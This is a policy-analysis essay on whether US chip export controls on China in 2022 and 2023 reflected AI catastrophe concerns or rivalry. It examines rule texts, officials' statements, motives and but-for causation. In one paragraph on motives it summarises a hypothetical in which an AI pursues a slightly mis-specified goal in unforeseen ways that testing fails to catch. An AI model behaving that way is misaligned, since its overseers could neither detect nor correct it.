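# Whether US AI chip export controls owed anything to AI risk concern

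## What the chip controls are and how they came about

In October 2022 the United States began requiring a government licence to sell China the most advanced chips used in artificial intelligence (AI) and the machines that make them. It tightened the rules in October 2023. Did fear that AI could cause a catastrophe, whoever builds it, help bring about these controls, or does rivalry with China explain them?

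The first rule came out 54 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT and months before the public warnings about AI in the spring of 2023, so those warnings cannot have caused it. The second rule came out after them, so comparing the two rules may show whether the warnings changed anything. But researchers had written about catastrophic AI risk for years before ChatGPT, and officials could have taken up the idea without any public campaign.

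### How an export control works

An export control is a legal rule that requires a government licence to export certain goods, software or technology to certain countries or buyers, or for certain uses. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the controls on commercial goods that also have military uses. Each entry on BIS's Commerce Control List has a code number, a technical description and a reason for control, such as national security or regional stability. An exporter finds the entry that matches its product and checks whether the product needs a licence for the destination country. BIS can also refuse a licence for unlisted goods, for instance when the buyer intends a military use, as the Congressional Research Service explained in *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021).

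When a company applies for a licence, the Commerce Department can grant or refuse it, and the Departments of State, Defense and Energy may also review the application. If the departments disagree, the dispute can go to a board of cabinet secretaries and finally to the president. The chance of approval depends heavily on the review policy that BIS attaches to the licence requirement. Under a "presumption of denial", the application will probably fail unless someone makes a strong case that the sale will not harm national security, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *SMIC, 60 More Entities Added to the Entity List* (2020). Under a milder policy, a lot of trade can continue. Between November 2020 and April 2021, BIS reportedly approved licences worth more than $100 billion for exports to two restricted Chinese companies, Huawei and SMIC, according to the Congressional Research Service's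 *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

Both of those companies were on the Entity List, which names companies and other bodies that BIS has reasonable cause to believe are involved, or might become involved, in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. Exporters need a licence to sell them even goods that other buyers in the same country can buy without one. A committee of officials from several departments adds a name by majority vote and removes one only by unanimous vote.

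The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the October 2022 rule as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public comments on it. Parts of it bound exporters on the day of release, and the public had until 12 December to comment. In the preamble, BIS (2022) cited urgency as its reason for not seeking comment on the equipment controls in advance. Motives are harder to establish because no public argument took place beforehand, so the evidence has to come from the rule's text, speeches, and officials' later statements.

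The legal power behind all this comes from the *Export Control Reform Act of 2018*, in which Congress set out the purposes that controls may serve:

- keeping goods out of weapons proliferation, terrorism, attacks on critical infrastructure, and military programmes that could threaten the United States or its allies
- preserving US military superiority and strengthening the defence industry
- carrying out US foreign policy, including the protection of human rights, and meeting international commitments
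- helping US forces to operate together with those of NATO and other close allies

Congress also declared that national security requires the United States to keep its lead in science and technology, and told officials to weigh the economic cost of any control. Nothing in the Act concerns harm that a technology might do in American hands, and an export control could do little to prevent such harm, since a US company needs no export licence to run chips at home. An official who feared an AI catastrophe would therefore have had to justify a chip rule in terms of weapons, military advantage or foreign policy. So the absence of catastrophe from a rule's text is weaker evidence than it might seem that officials were not worried about it.

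### Chips for AI, and who can make them

A chip is generally smaller than a postage stamp and contains billions of components that store, move and process data, according to the GAO, the audit office of Congress. Training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers using huge amounts of data, and most of the work is simple arithmetic on an enormous scale. An ordinary processor handles a few varied tasks in quick succession. A graphics processing unit (GPU), which engineers first developed to draw images, performs thousands of simple calculations at once, which suits AI training far better. Developers link thousands of GPUs to train a large model, so they need fast memory and fast connections between chips as well as fast chips. The American company Nvidia designs the leading GPUs, and another American company, AMD, competes with it.

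Very few companies can turn such designs into chips. *The United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase* (2023), a legal note published for the American Society of International Law, describes a process that takes up to two months and thousands of steps, in factories that cost billions of dollars and contain individual machines costing more than $100 million. At the time, US factories made only 12 percent of the world's chips and none of the most advanced. The United States was stronger in chip design, the software that designers use, and manufacturing equipment from Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research.

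The most advanced chip factories belong to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes Nvidia's chips. TSMC depends on ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns onto silicon. Japan's Tokyo Electron supplies other essential equipment.

Newcomers cannot easily enter the industry. The tools take years or even decades to develop, as Sheehan (2022) explained in *Biden's Unprecedented Semiconductor Bet*, and some of their parts, such as precision lasers and mirrors, come from a single firm. Designers, factories and toolmakers also improve by working with one another, so a country with only weak firms at each stage struggles to strengthen any of them. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, concluded that the United States and a few democratic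 allies can use export controls to stop advanced chips from spreading, because they are the only producers.

### Huawei, SMIC and ASML

The United States was denying computing technology to rivals long before the chip controls. From 1949 to 1994, it and its allies ran a committee, CoCom, that kept computers and much else from the Soviet bloc. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study of CoCom's record, treats the China controls as CoCom's successor. The first Trump administration revived the practice against particular Chinese companies.

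The controls began with telecommunications in May 2019, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put Huawei and 68 of its affiliates, in 26 countries and territories, on the Entity List. Applications for licenses to export to them would be presumptively denied. BIS's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) gave as its main example a US indictment that accused Huawei of breaking sanctions on Iran. The listing hurt Huawei less than the administration had promised. Gregory Allen, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told The Wire China in 2025 that suppliers said their goods were not US exports because they did not ship from the United States. Huawei could still order its advanced chips from factories in Taiwan or South Korea.

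BIS answered with the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. A version of the rule already existed, but in May 2020 BIS published a new one aimed at Huawei. In an example from the notice in the Federal Register (2020), the government's official journal, a factory outside the United States makes a chip to Huawei's design using a machine derived from certain US technology. The factory needs a US licence to deliver the chip to Huawei, even though the chip has never been in the United States. Almost every part of the world's chip industry has significant US inputs, so the rule had a very wide reach.

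The rule still left Huawei free to buy chips that other companies had designed. Three months later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) widened it to cover such foreign-made items in any transaction where Huawei is a party, whether as purchaser, go-between or end user.

These measures would have had much less effect if China had learned to make the chips itself, and SMIC was the Chinese company best placed to do so. BIS put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020. The Department of Commerce cited China's policy of "military-civil fusion", under which civilian technology is meant to serve the armed forces, and evidence of dealings between SMIC and the Chinese arms industry. BIS would presume to deny export licences only for items uniquely required to make chips at 10 nanometres or below. (The figure labels a generation of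 manufacturing, and smaller means more advanced.) So BIS was already setting controls by level of technology, though still only for one company and its affiliates.

The Dutch government, not the American one, licenses exports of ASML's machines, and reports from the period suggest that US diplomacy ended EUV sales to China. According to Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo lobbied the Dutch government, and White House officials shared a classified intelligence report with Prime Minister Mark Rutte. The trade journalist van Gerven, in *ASML forced to put Chinese EUV order on hold after US pressure*, added that Washington had no formal means of stopping the sale, and that the Dutch let the export licence lapse at about the time of Rutte's visit to the White House in July 2019. Fortune's *US widens chip controls,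 leans on Netherlands to stop fixing chipmaking machines* (2024) instead attributes the end of EUV sales to US rules of 2019, but the earlier reports are more convincing because they explain how the sale stopped.

By the end of 2020, US officials had tried most of the tools they would use in October 2022, with the stated aims of enforcing sanctions and holding back China's military. If concern about AI catastrophe had an influence, it was probably on the next step, when the government moved from targeting named companies to targeting a whole country and singled out the chips that train AI.

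### The rules of October 2022 and October 2023

That step took the Biden administration nearly two years. The Wire China interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials, many of them anonymously, and reported that work on controls for chipmaking equipment began as early as the presidential transition. Biden had approved the plan by early 2022. If this account is right, the decision came most of a year before ChatGPT, and the policy preceded the public alarm about AI by longer than the release dates suggest.

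Several things then set the timing. Talks with Japan and the Netherlands were moving slowly, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's newest chip, the H100. In August 2022 China held large military exercises around Taiwan after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited the island. One former official said the exercises made the need for speed clearer but denied that the controls were a direct response to them. Later that month the US government told Nvidia and AMD that they needed licences to sell their best GPUs to China.

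The October 2022 rule applied the same idea to the entire country. BIS put advanced AI chips, and computers containing them, on the control list and required a licence for any sale to China, in most cases with a presumption of denial. New foreign direct product rules extended the requirement to chips made abroad, so that factories in Taiwan could not supply China instead. BIS also restricted chipmaking equipment, the components Chinese firms would need to build it themselves, goods for supercomputers in China, and work by US citizens, residents and companies that helps Chinese factories make advanced chips. It reviewed licence applications less strictly for factories in China owned by American or allied companies. Its stated reasons were China's military modernisation, weapons design and surveillance. Sheehan considered the limits on components and people the important novelties. The equipment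 controls did not cover machines made abroad, so Washington needed help from the Netherlands and Japan, which both agreed by the end of January 2023 to impose similar controls.

Nvidia adapted by designing two chips for the Chinese market, the A800 and H800, with slower links to other chips, which put them just outside the rule. The October 2023 rule stopped those sales. BIS changed how it measures chip performance, widened the list of countries that need a licence, and extended the controls to the overseas operations of companies headquartered in China, which might otherwise have bought chips through a foreign subsidiary. A companion rule added detail to the equipment controls. BIS also put more Chinese companies in AI and advanced computing on the Entity List. Much of this fixed problems with the first rule, which complicates the before-and-after comparison, because a change made in October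 2023 may owe more to Nvidia's new chips than to anything people had said about AI in the meantime.

### Dates

- Late August 2022: US officials tell Nvidia that it needs a licence to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China.
- 7 October 2022: BIS releases the October 2022 rule.
- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- 22 March 2023: The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, publishes an open letter that asks AI developers to pause the training of the most powerful systems for at least six months.
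- 30 May 2023: The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, publishes a one-sentence statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic sign it.
- 17 October 2023: BIS releases the October 2023 rule and its companion on chipmaking equipment.
- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs an executive order on AI that requires developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government.

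## What counts as AI risk concern, and what it means for a policy to owe something to it

Comparing the two rules can reveal an influence only if we know what kind to look for. People have backed chip controls on China for at least four reasons, two of which don't require believing that AI is dangerous in itself. A concern can also affect a policy's timing, details or wording without being the reason the policy exists.

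### Four motives for the same controls

The competition motive is to keep China from gaining military, intelligence or economic power relative to the United States. With chips, that mostly means denying China better weapons and surveillance. The motive requires no particular view of AI. US controls on scientific and technological knowledge during the Cold War aimed at a lead in time over the Soviet Union, according to a history by Mario Daniels and John Krige reviewed in Phenomenal World's *Knowledge Regulation and National Security in Postwar America*. An official can reason the same way about AI chips, jet engines or machine tools.

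Someone with the race motive also expects transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change economies and the balance of power between states, and wants the United States to have it first. Karnofsky, writing for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk among other causes, defined this as AI that brings a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution (*Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). He put the chance of such AI within 20 years at 10 percent or more and expected its effects to be mostly good, so one can make the forecast without being afraid. One speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working* argued that the United States should be as far ahead as possible because whoever had the better AI would have the advantage in cyber conflict.

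Fear of catastrophic misuse is different because it applies to any user. A terrorist group might use AI to make a biological weapon, and it would matter little whether an American or Chinese developer had built the model. Chip controls could reduce this danger by limiting how many developers can build such models, and therefore how many models could leak or be released without safeguards.

Finally, people might lose control of AI systems. In a scenario Karnofsky described, programmers give a system a goal that differs slightly from what they meant. As the system becomes more capable, it pursues that goal in ways they did not foresee, and testing may not reveal the problem because it arises only in complicated real situations. Institutions racing one another may also skip precautions. Chip controls have an uncertain effect on this risk. They might give American developers a lead comfortable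 enough to let them slow down, but they might also intensify the race.

One way to separate the four is to ask who would still be worried if only American companies could build advanced AI.

| Motive | Would it remain if only American companies could build advanced AI? | What else would the person probably support? |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Hardly, as far as AI is concerned | Controls on other military technology |
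| Race | No, because the United States would have won | Faster AI development at home |
| Fear of misuse | Yes | Safeguards and tight security at American AI companies |
| Fear of losing control | Yes | Safety testing, slower development, agreements with China |

### The strict sense and the wide sense

In the strict sense, AI risk concern means fear of catastrophic misuse or of losing control of AI. This fits how researchers usually sort the dangers. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the 2026 International AI Safety Report has three categories, none of which is one country falling behind another: malicious use, malfunctions (which include loss of control), and systemic risks such as effects on jobs.

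Some writers use the term more widely to include the race motive, and they have a serious argument. Karnofsky himself listed authoritarians next to terrorists among the people who might misuse AI. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, developed the point much further in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He separated misuse for destruction from misuse for seizing power, and thought the second was probably the greater worry. Dictators today need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse, but dictators with AI would not have to rely on them. Amodei also feared that the country with the best AI could use it to build still better AI, and that others might then struggle to catch up. He put the Chinese Communist Party at the top of his list of dangerous actors and called blocking its access to chips and chipmaking tools "perhaps the most important single action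 we can take".

The two senses are hard to keep apart in a second essay by Amodei, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026). He listed chip export controls, along with transparency laws, among the measures that "safety advocates" had been promoting. But he made his main case for export controls under the heading of leadership by democracies, where he compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines.

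Zilan Qian objected that Americans who call export controls "AI safety" damage cooperation on safety with Chinese researchers. A reply, *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, defended the label, arguing that existential risk grows as powerful AI spreads and that export controls reduce this risk by slowing the spread. But the reply conceded that people who agree that fewer actors should control powerful AI will not agree on which actors those should be. It also proposed widening "AI safety" further to include human rights abuses by users of AI.

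The strict sense is more useful for a question about causes. The wish to be ahead of a rival would exist even if AI were perfectly safe, and if it counts as risk concern, so does much of ordinary great-power politics. But Amodei's position is a borderline case, because he also named democratic governments and AI companies, the kind of business he runs, as possible abusers of AI. Fear of tyranny by whoever controls the technology comes close to the strict sense, unlike fear that China in particular will win.

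If officials expected transformative AI and wanted it in American hands, the controls could owe a great deal to AI risk concern in the wide sense and nothing in the strict one. Some accounts blur these two senses. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, which is critical of the controls, traces them to a fear that China would misuse AI or be first to reach AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work). These might be two motives or one, depending on what kind of misuse is meant.

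### Three hard cases

An official who expects human-level AI within a few years and is afraid only of China having it has the race motive, and counts as worried about AI risk in the wide sense but not in the strict one. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, sounded fairly close to this in The Cognitive Revolution's *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China* (2025). He took transformative AI seriously, but said that the original impetus for the controls was to avoid handing a competitor something it could use against the United States. He also said that he took existential risk seriously, but a person can be worried in the strict sense and still support a particular policy for some other reason.

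The second case is a rule that mentions nuclear weapons, as the October 2022 rule does. The mention alone doesn't show concern about AI risk, even though nuclear war would be a catastrophe. Weapons designers use supercomputers to simulate explosions, so a government that wants to slow a rival's weapons programme has reason to restrict supercomputers even if nobody ever runs an AI model on them. If a worry would remain even if the computers ran no AI, it is a worry about computing power in a rival's hands. The fear that AI might teach a novice to build a bomb is different, because it concerns people who could not otherwise make such a weapon, whereas China has had nuclear weapons since 1964.

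The third case involves funding. In January 2019, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $55 million over five years to launch CSET, a think tank at Georgetown, and filed it under potential risks from advanced AI. Suppose CSET then argues for chip controls because democracies should stay ahead of China. Does the resulting policy owe something to AI risk concern?

The policy does owe something to AI risk concern in one respect, because without the concern there might have been no grant, and without the grant perhaps no argument. But evidence of the foundation's purpose doesn't show how the think tank reasoned. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2019) said that national security circles were too focused on technological superiority, and warned that pursuing it single-mindedly could make accidents and arms races much more likely. The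 foundation hoped that well-informed advice would correct this. If the think tank's work instead helped officials pursue superiority, the funder's concern would have contributed to a policy that the funder had some reason to fear.

People can also support the same policy and disagree about its purpose, so we can't infer much about someone's reasons from their support for export controls. The blogger Zvi, who is worried that AI might kill everyone, agreed with Amodei on the controls in *On The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) but thought Amodei's adversarial framing was unlikely to lead to good outcomes.

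### Five ways a policy can owe something to a concern

The most ambitious claim is that the policy originated in the concern, meaning that people who held the concern, or ideas that came out of it, put the policy on the agenda. Jacob Davis made a claim of this kind in the socialist magazine Jacobin. According to the summary *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China*, Davis held that longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future and so to the risk of extinction, were key players in Biden's decision. Good evidence would be memos, drafts or first-hand accounts in which someone proposes the controls because of the danger from AI. As the CSET case suggests, careers and grants are weaker evidence, because they show that people were in contact but not why they acted. Evidence that officials without the concern had already proposed the controls would count against the claim.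 Ideas complicate the question further because people can adopt them without sharing the concern that produced them. An official might learn from a safety researcher that computing power drives progress in AI, and conclude only that China should have less computing power.

AI risk concern can also affect the timing of a policy. Showing this requires evidence, preferably from records made at the time, that officials moved faster after a warning or an alarming demonstration. A warning that came before the rule is not enough by itself. In 2022, officials had other reasons for haste, including Nvidia's forthcoming H100 and the slow talks with allies. The more fully such reasons explain the date, the weaker the case that concern about AI risk affected it.

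A rule's scope is the set of goods, countries and users it covers, and the technical thresholds it sets. Scope is potentially the best evidence of motive, since drafters had to choose the details and the details are public. But many details fit several motives. Someone who wants to win a race and someone who fears a bioweapon would both have reason to single out AI chips. The useful details are those we would expect from one motive but not the others. Drafters who feared misuse by anyone would restrict model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, because whoever has them can run it. They would also have a reason to cover countries other than China. A rule that targets one rival's armed forces and supercomputing programme, and does not cover model weights, fits the competition motive better.

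More recently, in 2026, the White House placed export controls on two of Anthropic's AI models and soon removed them. CEPA's *Mythos Danger False Alarm* (2026) reported that the controls were imposed because one of the models made hacking easier, and argued that the government had overstated the danger. Those controls applied directly to the technology whose abilities worried the government, whereas chip controls restrict an input to AI that can also be used for any other kind of computing.

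Official justification means the reasons the government gives in the rule itself and in formal statements. A passage warning that AI could help anyone cause mass deaths, or could escape human control, would be strong evidence that the concern had become part of the government's case. The absence of such a passage is weaker evidence against the concern having played a part, because officials had to write within the purposes the law allows and may have left out a motive that mattered. They may also have added one late because it was convenient.

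Public rhetoric, meaning how politicians, companies and commentators talk about the controls, is the easiest influence to demonstrate and the least important. A few speeches or articles that present the controls as protection against dangerous AI are enough to demonstrate it. A public debate in which hardly anyone says such things, or in which only outsiders do, would count against it. Amodei's essays show that prominent people in AI safety supported the controls in 2026, but an endorsement more than three years after a decision is not evidence of why anyone made it.

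### When a real motive makes no difference

When people say a concern caused something, they usually mean it would not have happened without that concern. Lawyers call this a but-for cause. The Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, illustrates the idea with a car accident in its model jury instructions, *10.3 Civil Rights—Title VII—Disparate Treatment—“Because of” Defined* (2022). One driver runs a red light and the other fails to signal a turn. If either had driven properly, there would have been no crash, so each mistake is a but-for cause. The method is to change one thing at a time and see whether the outcome changes. A but-for cause does not have to be the only cause, or even the main one.

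A contributing cause is anything that helped to bring the outcome about. Both drivers' mistakes were contributing causes as well as but-for causes, but a contributing cause can fail the but-for test. Suppose a family calls off a picnic because heavy rain is forecast and because one of the children has a fever. Either reason would have been enough, so without one they would still have stayed at home because of the other. By the but-for test, neither reason made a difference, although the family acted on both.

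This is overdetermination, in which each of several causes is sufficient alone. When two wrongdoers each do enough to cause the whole harm, the law holds both liable even though neither passes the but-for test, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* explains. The law treats pre-emption differently. If the parents had cancelled on Friday because of the fever, before anyone looked at the forecast, the rain would have played no part, even though it would have kept them at home on Saturday. Similarly, a worry about AI that reached officials only after Biden had approved the plan for the controls could not have produced that decision, though it could still have affected the details that officials settled later.

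In *Mt. Healthy City School District Board of Education v. Doyle* (1977), the US Supreme Court considered a motive that was real but may not have changed the decision. An Ohio school board had decided not to rehire a teacher because, according to the superintendent's letter to him, he had told a radio station about a memo on how teachers should dress and had made obscene gestures at students. The lower courts treated the call to the station as constitutionally protected speech and ordered the board to take him back because the call had played a "substantial part" in the decision. The Supreme Court accepted that the call had been a motive, but held that the lower court should also have asked whether the board would have made the same decision without it.

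Officials who backed the chip controls could have been in the same position as that school board. Some may have sincerely feared AI, and even said so in meetings, while the case against arming a rival was already enough to get the controls adopted. A real motive can also have no effect because the person who holds it has no say in the decision, or because everyone else has already agreed.

Coalitions make this harder to judge. *Export Controls Are AI Safety* describes three groups of supporters: China hawks, protectionists, and researchers worried about existential risk. If any two of these groups would have been enough to get a policy adopted, no single group was necessary, but it would be odd to say that none contributed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes legal cases with the same structure, in which courts hold the contributors liable.

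For the chip controls, the but-for question is whether BIS would have issued the same rules if nobody involved had worried about catastrophe and all else had been equal. The closest thing to a test is how the government acted when that worry was apparently absent. It cut off Huawei and SMIC over sanctions and military ties, so those grounds were enough for controls on named companies, though they may not have been enough for controls on a whole country's access to AI chips. Officials' recollections can help, but people remember what they thought more reliably than they can judge what they would have done otherwise. The answer may also differ between parts of the policy. The United States might have restricted chips anyway, and a few worried officials might still have changed where the threshold fell.

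## What the October 2022 rule says and what it covers

The October 2022 rule has a preamble, in which BIS gave its reasons, and longer amendments to the export regulations, which set the limits on chips, computers and factories. The reasons are mostly military. The limits show that BIS was more interested in AI than its stated reasons suggest. Neither part contains anything about AI being dangerous regardless of who uses it. How much that counts against an influence from AI risk concern depends on what BIS was free to write and regulate.

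### The reasons BIS gave

The Bureau of Industry and Security put military uses first among the dangers it described. It wrote that China was using advanced computers to make its military decisions, planning and logistics faster and more accurate. It said China was also using them to improve autonomous military systems, such as those for radar, jamming and signals intelligence (intercepting an enemy's communications and other signals).

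BIS next discussed the design and testing of weapons, including nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It named two Chinese supercomputers, TianHe-1A and TianHe-2, that the National University of Defense Technology had built with American processors. US officials believed China used them in nuclear weapons work. BIS also quoted an April 2021 US intelligence assessment that China would at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade. These passages concern improvements to China's nuclear arsenal, which a government could fear without considering AI at all.

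BIS's human rights argument was more directly about AI. The agency wrote that China was using advanced AI tools to monitor and track its citizens without regard for their basic rights. The rule also widened the controls on foreign-made goods for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List. Most are supercomputing centres, chip designers and universities, but the 28 include SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu, which are best known for facial recognition.

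China's policy of military-civil fusion explains why BIS restricted sales to everyone in China and not only to the army and police. BIS argued that the policy makes it harder to tell which goods are meant for military use. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, which Gregory Allen wrote for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in October 2022, describes an earlier attempt to restrict only military buyers. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its high-end Xeon processors to Chinese military supercomputing centres. Shell companies bought the chips instead, and the National University of Defense Technology went on using them to build some of the world's leading supercomputers. Allen concluded that the Biden administration had given up trying to supply Chinese companies without supplying the Chinese military. Military concerns are therefore enough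 to explain the move from restricting named companies to restricting a whole country, which is where concern about AI catastrophe might most plausibly have made a difference.

BIS also noted that China had announced its intention to lead the world in AI by 2030, but did not explain why that would be bad. In the same sentence, it mentioned China's progress towards exascale supercomputers, which perform at least a billion billion calculations per second, and it then turned directly to military uses. At the end of the paragraph, BIS wrote that it meant to limit China's ability to "further develop AI and 'supercomputer' capabilities" for uses contrary to US interests. This is the closest the preamble comes to the race motive, though even this statement is limited to particular uses. No other paragraph of the rule mentions AI by name.

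In the rule's text, BIS did not mention terrorists or criminals misusing AI, accidents involving AI systems, or people losing control of them. Some related words appear, but they refer to other things. The chips carry an "anti-terrorism" control, for example, a standard code that requires a licence for exports to Iran, Syria and North Korea. Biological weapons appear once, in a list of activities that the law already tells the government to control. The phrase "modifiable weights" comes from a technical note and relates to counting the operations of a chip's circuits, not to exporting a trained model.

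Alan Estevez, the head of BIS, was more emphatic than the preamble when he spoke on 27 October at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. According to the transcript, CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022), he called the agency's actions "purely about national security" and denied that they were meant to destroy China's economy. An analyst from the Carnegie Endowment asked whether he had weighed the harm to China's civilian economy, which might exceed the harm to its military. Estevez answered that national security would outweigh it. He had spent much of his career buying weapons and running logistics for the Pentagon, and he listed the uses of the best chips as sensors, radar, precision-guided weapons, autonomous vehicles and AI for repression.

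Estevez had been reviewing export policy towards China, and people kept asking him when the review would end. He said it would end "when the Chinese change their behavior". That answer makes sense from someone worried about a rival, but much less from someone worried about what AI could do in anybody's hands, because better behaviour by China would not make the technology safe.

### Sullivan's broader aim

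Three weeks before the rule, on 16 September 2022, Jake Sullivan had described a more ambitious policy. He was speaking to the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that works on technology and national security, and the White House published his remarks. The United States, he said, had previously used a "sliding scale", under which it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. That was no longer enough. For foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, the country had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible". (Logic chips process data and memory chips store it.)

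This goes well beyond the preamble. If the only purpose were to keep American chips out of Chinese missiles and surveillance systems, BIS could in principle relax once it had found a reliable way to do that, whereas a lead can always be larger. Sullivan also argued that export controls could go beyond prevention, harming adversaries and weakening their forces over time. He pointed to the restrictions that the United States and its allies had imposed on Russia earlier that year, which he said had forced Russia to put chips from dishwashers into military equipment.

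Sullivan grouped AI with microelectronics and quantum information systems in one of three families of technology that he said would matter most over the coming decade. The other two were biotechnology and clean energy. He called all three "force multipliers" and said that leadership in each was a national security imperative. Because he made the same argument about clean energy, it does not depend on any forecast about transformative AI, though he may well have had one.

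People who fear catastrophic misuse of AI often worry that it will help someone make a biological weapon, but Sullivan did not mention weapons in his remarks on biotechnology. He said that scientists could now read, write and edit genetic code, that this had made biology programmable, and that together with advances in computing it promised breakthroughs. His examples were drug discovery and the manufacture of chemicals and materials.

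A week before the rule came out, a moderator asked Tarun Chhabra, who ran technology policy on Sullivan's staff at the National Security Council, what criteria the administration used to choose which technologies to restrict (Brookings, *Global China*, 2022). Chhabra said it looked for technologies that are central to their field and hard to reproduce, because there is no point in restricting something a country can copy overnight. He added that blocking an American sale makes no sense if a foreign company will simply take the customer. He gave chipmaking equipment as the clearest case, and repeated that the United States had to try to "extend absolute advantage" in the most critical technologies. These criteria concern whether a control will work and preserve a lead, and he did not mention in his answer how dangerous the technology might be.

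*New Chip Export Controls and the Sullivan Tech Doctrine with Kevin Wolf* (Schneider and Zhang 2022), published four days after the rule, is an interview with a lawyer and former head of export administration at BIS. Wolf explained that Cold War export controls had a broad strategic purpose, but that from the 1990s Western governments mostly restricted goods with an identifiable connection to particular weapons. In 2018 Congress told agencies to look for "emerging and foundational" technologies beyond that tradition without saying what national security meant outside it. Wolf thought Sullivan's speech was the first clear answer from either the Trump or the Biden administration.

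Even so, Wolf found nothing in the rule to suggest a purely economic motive. He explained that modern weapons require advanced computing, which requires advanced chips, which require special machines, software and skilled people. Earlier controls applied to items closer to the weapons themselves, such as chips that could withstand radiation or worked at a frequency used by military radar. The new rule applied several steps further back, to goods whose uses were overwhelmingly commercial. Wolf represented many of the affected companies, so he had some reason to notice protectionism if it was there.

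Other observers placed more emphasis on the US lead over China. CSIS's *A Seismic Shift* considered Sullivan's words alongside the rule and concluded that the government meant to dramatically slow Chinese development, if not freeze it. It also quoted Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, who called the controls "our defensive strategy" and said they would stop China from getting to the next step.

The preamble and the speech are fairly easy to reconcile, because a government that wants the largest possible military advantage will also want a large lead in the technology behind it. Both express the competition motive, and the speech is also consistent with the race motive. We have to look at the numbers to see whether AI mattered more than officials were saying in public.

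### The chip thresholds

Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence for China if it met two conditions at once. It had to be capable of exchanging data with other chips at a total of 600 gigabytes per second or more, not counting traffic with its working memory. It also had to score at least 4,800 on a measure of processing power, which BIS defined as follows:

score = operations per second (in trillions) × bit length of each operation

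Bit length is the number of binary digits a chip uses for each number, and more digits make the arithmetic more precise. Most chips can work at several bit lengths and are faster at the shorter ones. BIS told exporters to use the bit length that gives the highest score, at the top speed the manufacturer advertises. In BIS's example, a chip exactly meets the threshold if it performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second.

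Nvidia's A100 was the best-known chip the rule blocked. The table uses the speeds Nvidia published for the A100 (Nvidia, 2021) and its predecessor, the V100 (Nvidia, 2019).

| Chip and arithmetic | Trillions of operations per second | Bit length | Score | At least 4,800? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100, 16-bit | 312 | 16 | 4,992 | Yes |
| A100, 8-bit | 624 | 8 | 4,992 | Yes |
| A100, 64-bit, fastest mode | 19.5 | 64 | 1,248 | No |
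| A100, 64-bit, standard mode | 9.7 | 64 | 621 | No |
| V100, 16-bit | 125 | 16 | 2,000 | No |

The A100 exceeds the processing threshold by only 4 percent, and its main link to other chips runs at exactly the transfer-rate threshold of 600 gigabytes per second. (Nvidia also advertises processing speeds twice as high for calculations that can skip zeros, but BIS told exporters to ignore those.) The V100 scores less than half the processing threshold, and its transfer rate is half the threshold. BIS almost certainly chose both numbers to cover the A100 and everything better, which is also why Nvidia could avoid the rule with the A800 just by slowing the links.

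Developers train AI models mostly with low-precision arithmetic, because small rounding errors do little harm. Simulating a nuclear explosion usually takes 64-bit arithmetic, and Nvidia describes the A100's fastest 64-bit instructions as meant for high-performance computing, which includes such simulations. A chip that did only 64-bit arithmetic would need to perform 75 trillion operations per second to reach the threshold of 4,800, nearly four times what the A100 can do. The A100 therefore needs a licence because of its speed at the arithmetic used in AI, not the arithmetic used in weapons design.

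BIS may still have cared about weapons simulation. The rule's formula gives a 64-bit operation four times the weight of a 16-bit one, so a sufficiently fast simulation chip would also need a licence. And once the A100 can't be sold in China, a Chinese weapons laboratory can't buy it either, whatever it intended to run.

The transfer-rate condition is similarly ambiguous. Allen read it as an attempt to single out chips that engineers connect in large numbers to train and run big AI models, while leaving China free to buy powerful chips for individual machines such as games consoles. That reading seems right but incomplete, because simulations also run on thousands of connected processors, and Allen himself mentioned supercomputing facilities alongside data centres.

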